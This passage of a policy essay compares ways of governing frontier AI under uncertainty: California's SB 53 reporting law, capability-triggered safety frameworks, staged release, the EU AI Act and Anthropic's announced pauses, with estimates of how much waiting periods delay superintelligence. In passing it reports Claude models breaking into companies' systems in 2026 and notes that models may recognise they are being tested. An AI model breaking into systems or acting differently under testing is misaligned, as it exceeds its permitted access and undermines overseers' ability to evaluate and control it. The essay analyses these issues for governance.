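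The legislature followed with SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of AI. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* describes these provisions.

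If the danger isn't real, the law wastes some staff time, and the legislature can repeal it without anyone having to rebuild anything. Its main benefit is evidence, which can be valuable even when a stricter rule would be premature. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 300, and a strict rule that costs 40 would prevent it. Adopting the rule now means paying 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30. A reporting scheme costs 2 and, if the danger is real, has an even chance of revealing it in time. The government can then wait and adopt the strict rule only if the reports call for it, so the scheme is worth

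(0.1 × 0.5 × (300 − 40)) − 2 = 11

The scheme would be worthwhile even if it revealed a real danger only one time in 13, but it would be useless against a danger that shows no signs before it causes harm.

SB 53 may miss some of the most useful warning signs. Legislators limited several kinds of critical incident to those that cause harm. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The Claude models that broke into companies' systems in 2026 apparently injured nobody, did far less than $1 billion in damage and didn't try to deceive Anthropic, so the law probably didn't require a report. The public will also see only an anonymous annual summary of the reports, starting in January 2027. OpenAI's open disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for break-ins by its own models, and an anonymous summary months later would have been much less likely to do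 so.

The legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year, which will take effect only if the legislature passes them. This is slower than Parson would like. The law sets no standard for what the published plans must contain. Parson observes that environmental impact assessments have often become mere procedure, and these plans could too.

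An attempt in Congress to block state AI laws failed in 2025, but people still disagree about whether a federal law should override them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes and endorses Amodei's view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

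### Commitments triggered by what a model can do

Several leading developers have published frameworks that call for stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a particular dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. If the ability never appears, this commitment requires little beyond the testing, so people can agree on it even if they disagree about how likely the danger is. It can also prevent permanent harm, but only if the developer tests the model before anyone can steal or misuse it.

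A developer can usually change its own safety commitments, which weakens them as safeguards. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer made that promise unconditionally. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company can reasonably argue that its own restraint achieves little if others go ahead. But commitments that companies can relax under competitive pressure offer the least protection when companies are racing.

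SB 53 helps a little. It requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds and to comply with their own frameworks. They can still rewrite a framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Thresholds also leave room for wishful thinking. Parson describes work by Donald Ludwig and colleagues, who argue that when nobody knows exactly how many fish people can safely catch, political pressure leads officials to favour a bigger catch, so people overfish despite laws meant to prevent it. An AI developer is under similar pressure when a test result falls close to a threshold, and the result is even harder to interpret if the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

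Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei suggests a federal AI centre could decide when to do so. Parson proposed this kind of delegation to a technical body, and it would take the decision away from the developer.

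Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that the government should have this power. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects officials to face contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei is open to a cap but prefers rules tied to safeguards, since these reward companies for making their models safer. A cap is probably easier to enforce, because inspectors can measure computing power much more reliably than safety.

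### Staged and restricted release

A developer that first releases a model to a few people can withdraw it before many depend on it. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000. If 1,000 users have ten conversations each, the harm will occur once on average, with a 63% chance that it occurs at least once. If 100 million users have ten conversations each, it will occur about 100,000 times.

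This measure comes closest of the five to what Collingridge recommended. It produces evidence at a small scale, the developer can lift it step by step, and if the model is safe, the only loss is some delay. It defends well against entrenchment. But it protects against irreversible harm only if the first few users can't cause such harm, and the protection ends if the developer publishes the weights.

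Ordinary staged release also does nothing about what a model might do inside the company before any customer uses it. Anthropic has begun to address this gap. In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that the company delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company keeps to limits like these. Anthropic has therefore brought in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and given them "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company, and Lifland supports the idea.

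### Rules fixed in advance

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but most of its rules were to apply later to give companies time to prepare. Bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The rules for most "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to apply in August 2026.

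In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the start to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules.

The bans are a good defence against entrenchment. Banning a practice before an industry depends on it is fairly cheap, because nobody has to compensate investors or find new jobs for staff. The rules for high-risk systems are a bigger gamble, because companies have to pay to comply whether or not a system would have done harm.

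The delay has shown that legislators can correct an early rule, but doing so took a new agreement between the EU's institutions, and companies that prepared on time got no reward. Most high-risk systems can also spread for 16 more months before the rules apply. The Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their makers significantly change the design, so a later start probably leaves more systems permanently exempt.

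Some parts of the Act are easier to adjust. It presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most powerful if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. The Act also binds competing companies equally, which a voluntary commitment can't do.

### Pauses

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 describes several delays at Anthropic besides the one in internal use. The company postponed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, so it was strictly precautionary.

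Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. It is trying out a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, six more generations of Claude will reach a critical level of ability. In that case, the waits would add up to 84 days. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down a little.

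*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Lifland, Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how long such measures would delay ASI. Amodei proposes making the longer waits in the table a legal requirement and letting an agency extend them.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
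| 14-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

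The six-week delay achieves so little on this measure because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model, but its effect is limited because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he thinks the figure of 2–3 days is slightly too low. His estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that it stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

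But a pause can be useful even if it barely slows AI down. If a thief copies a model's weights, Anthropic can't get them back. Six weeks of security work could prevent that loss, a benefit the estimate of 2–3 days doesn't include. The 14-day wait also gives testers a chance to find a fault before the model helps to build its successor. Two weeks may be too short if nobody looks hard, since some of the break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed for months.

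Anthropic can lift its own pauses whenever it likes. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders also can't be sure how much the company has given up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that it may have reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replies that someone would probably blow the whistle if the pause were a cover for racing ahead.

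How long a pause should be depends partly on how hard alignment is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for slowing down enough for safety work to catch up. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, since an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first. He also calls six weeks a very substantial delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

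Lifland thinks that people need many years to learn how to align a superintelligence reliably, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

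A pause of many years would also hold back medicines and other benefits for everyone alive, so it needs much stronger reasons than a pause of six weeks. Amodei and Lifland both take the danger seriously, but they disagree about how long the safety work will take and whether China would cooperate. A short pause could help answer the first question if researchers use it to test their methods, and the second if governments use it to start talks.

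### How the five measures compare

| Measure | What it keeps possible | Cost if the danger isn't real | Who can lift it | Evidence it produces | What it mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Correcting problems before dependence grows | Low | The legislature | A lot, if near-accidents count | Limits entrenchment |
| Commitments triggered by capabilities | Adding safeguards before a dangerous model gets out | Low | Usually the developer | Test results, which can mislead | Prevents irreversible harm |
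| Staged or restricted release | Withdrawing a model while few people use it | Some delay | The developer | A lot, at a small scale | Limits entrenchment; prevents some irreversible harm |
| Rules fixed in advance | Stopping harmful uses before an industry depends on them | Low for narrow bans, high for broad rules | Legislators, slowly | Little, apart from any reports they require | Limits entrenchment |
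| Pauses | Finishing other safeguards in time | Low for weeks, very high for years | Whoever imposed them | None, unless people use the time for testing | Buys time |

Disclosure is the easiest of the five to justify, but it does little against a disaster that comes without warning. The commitments and pauses that could prevent such a disaster are mostly voluntary, so the companies with the most to gain from going ahead can drop them. This is a good reason to write a few capability triggers into law and let a technical agency adjust them. The agency would sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it could allow that model's release later.
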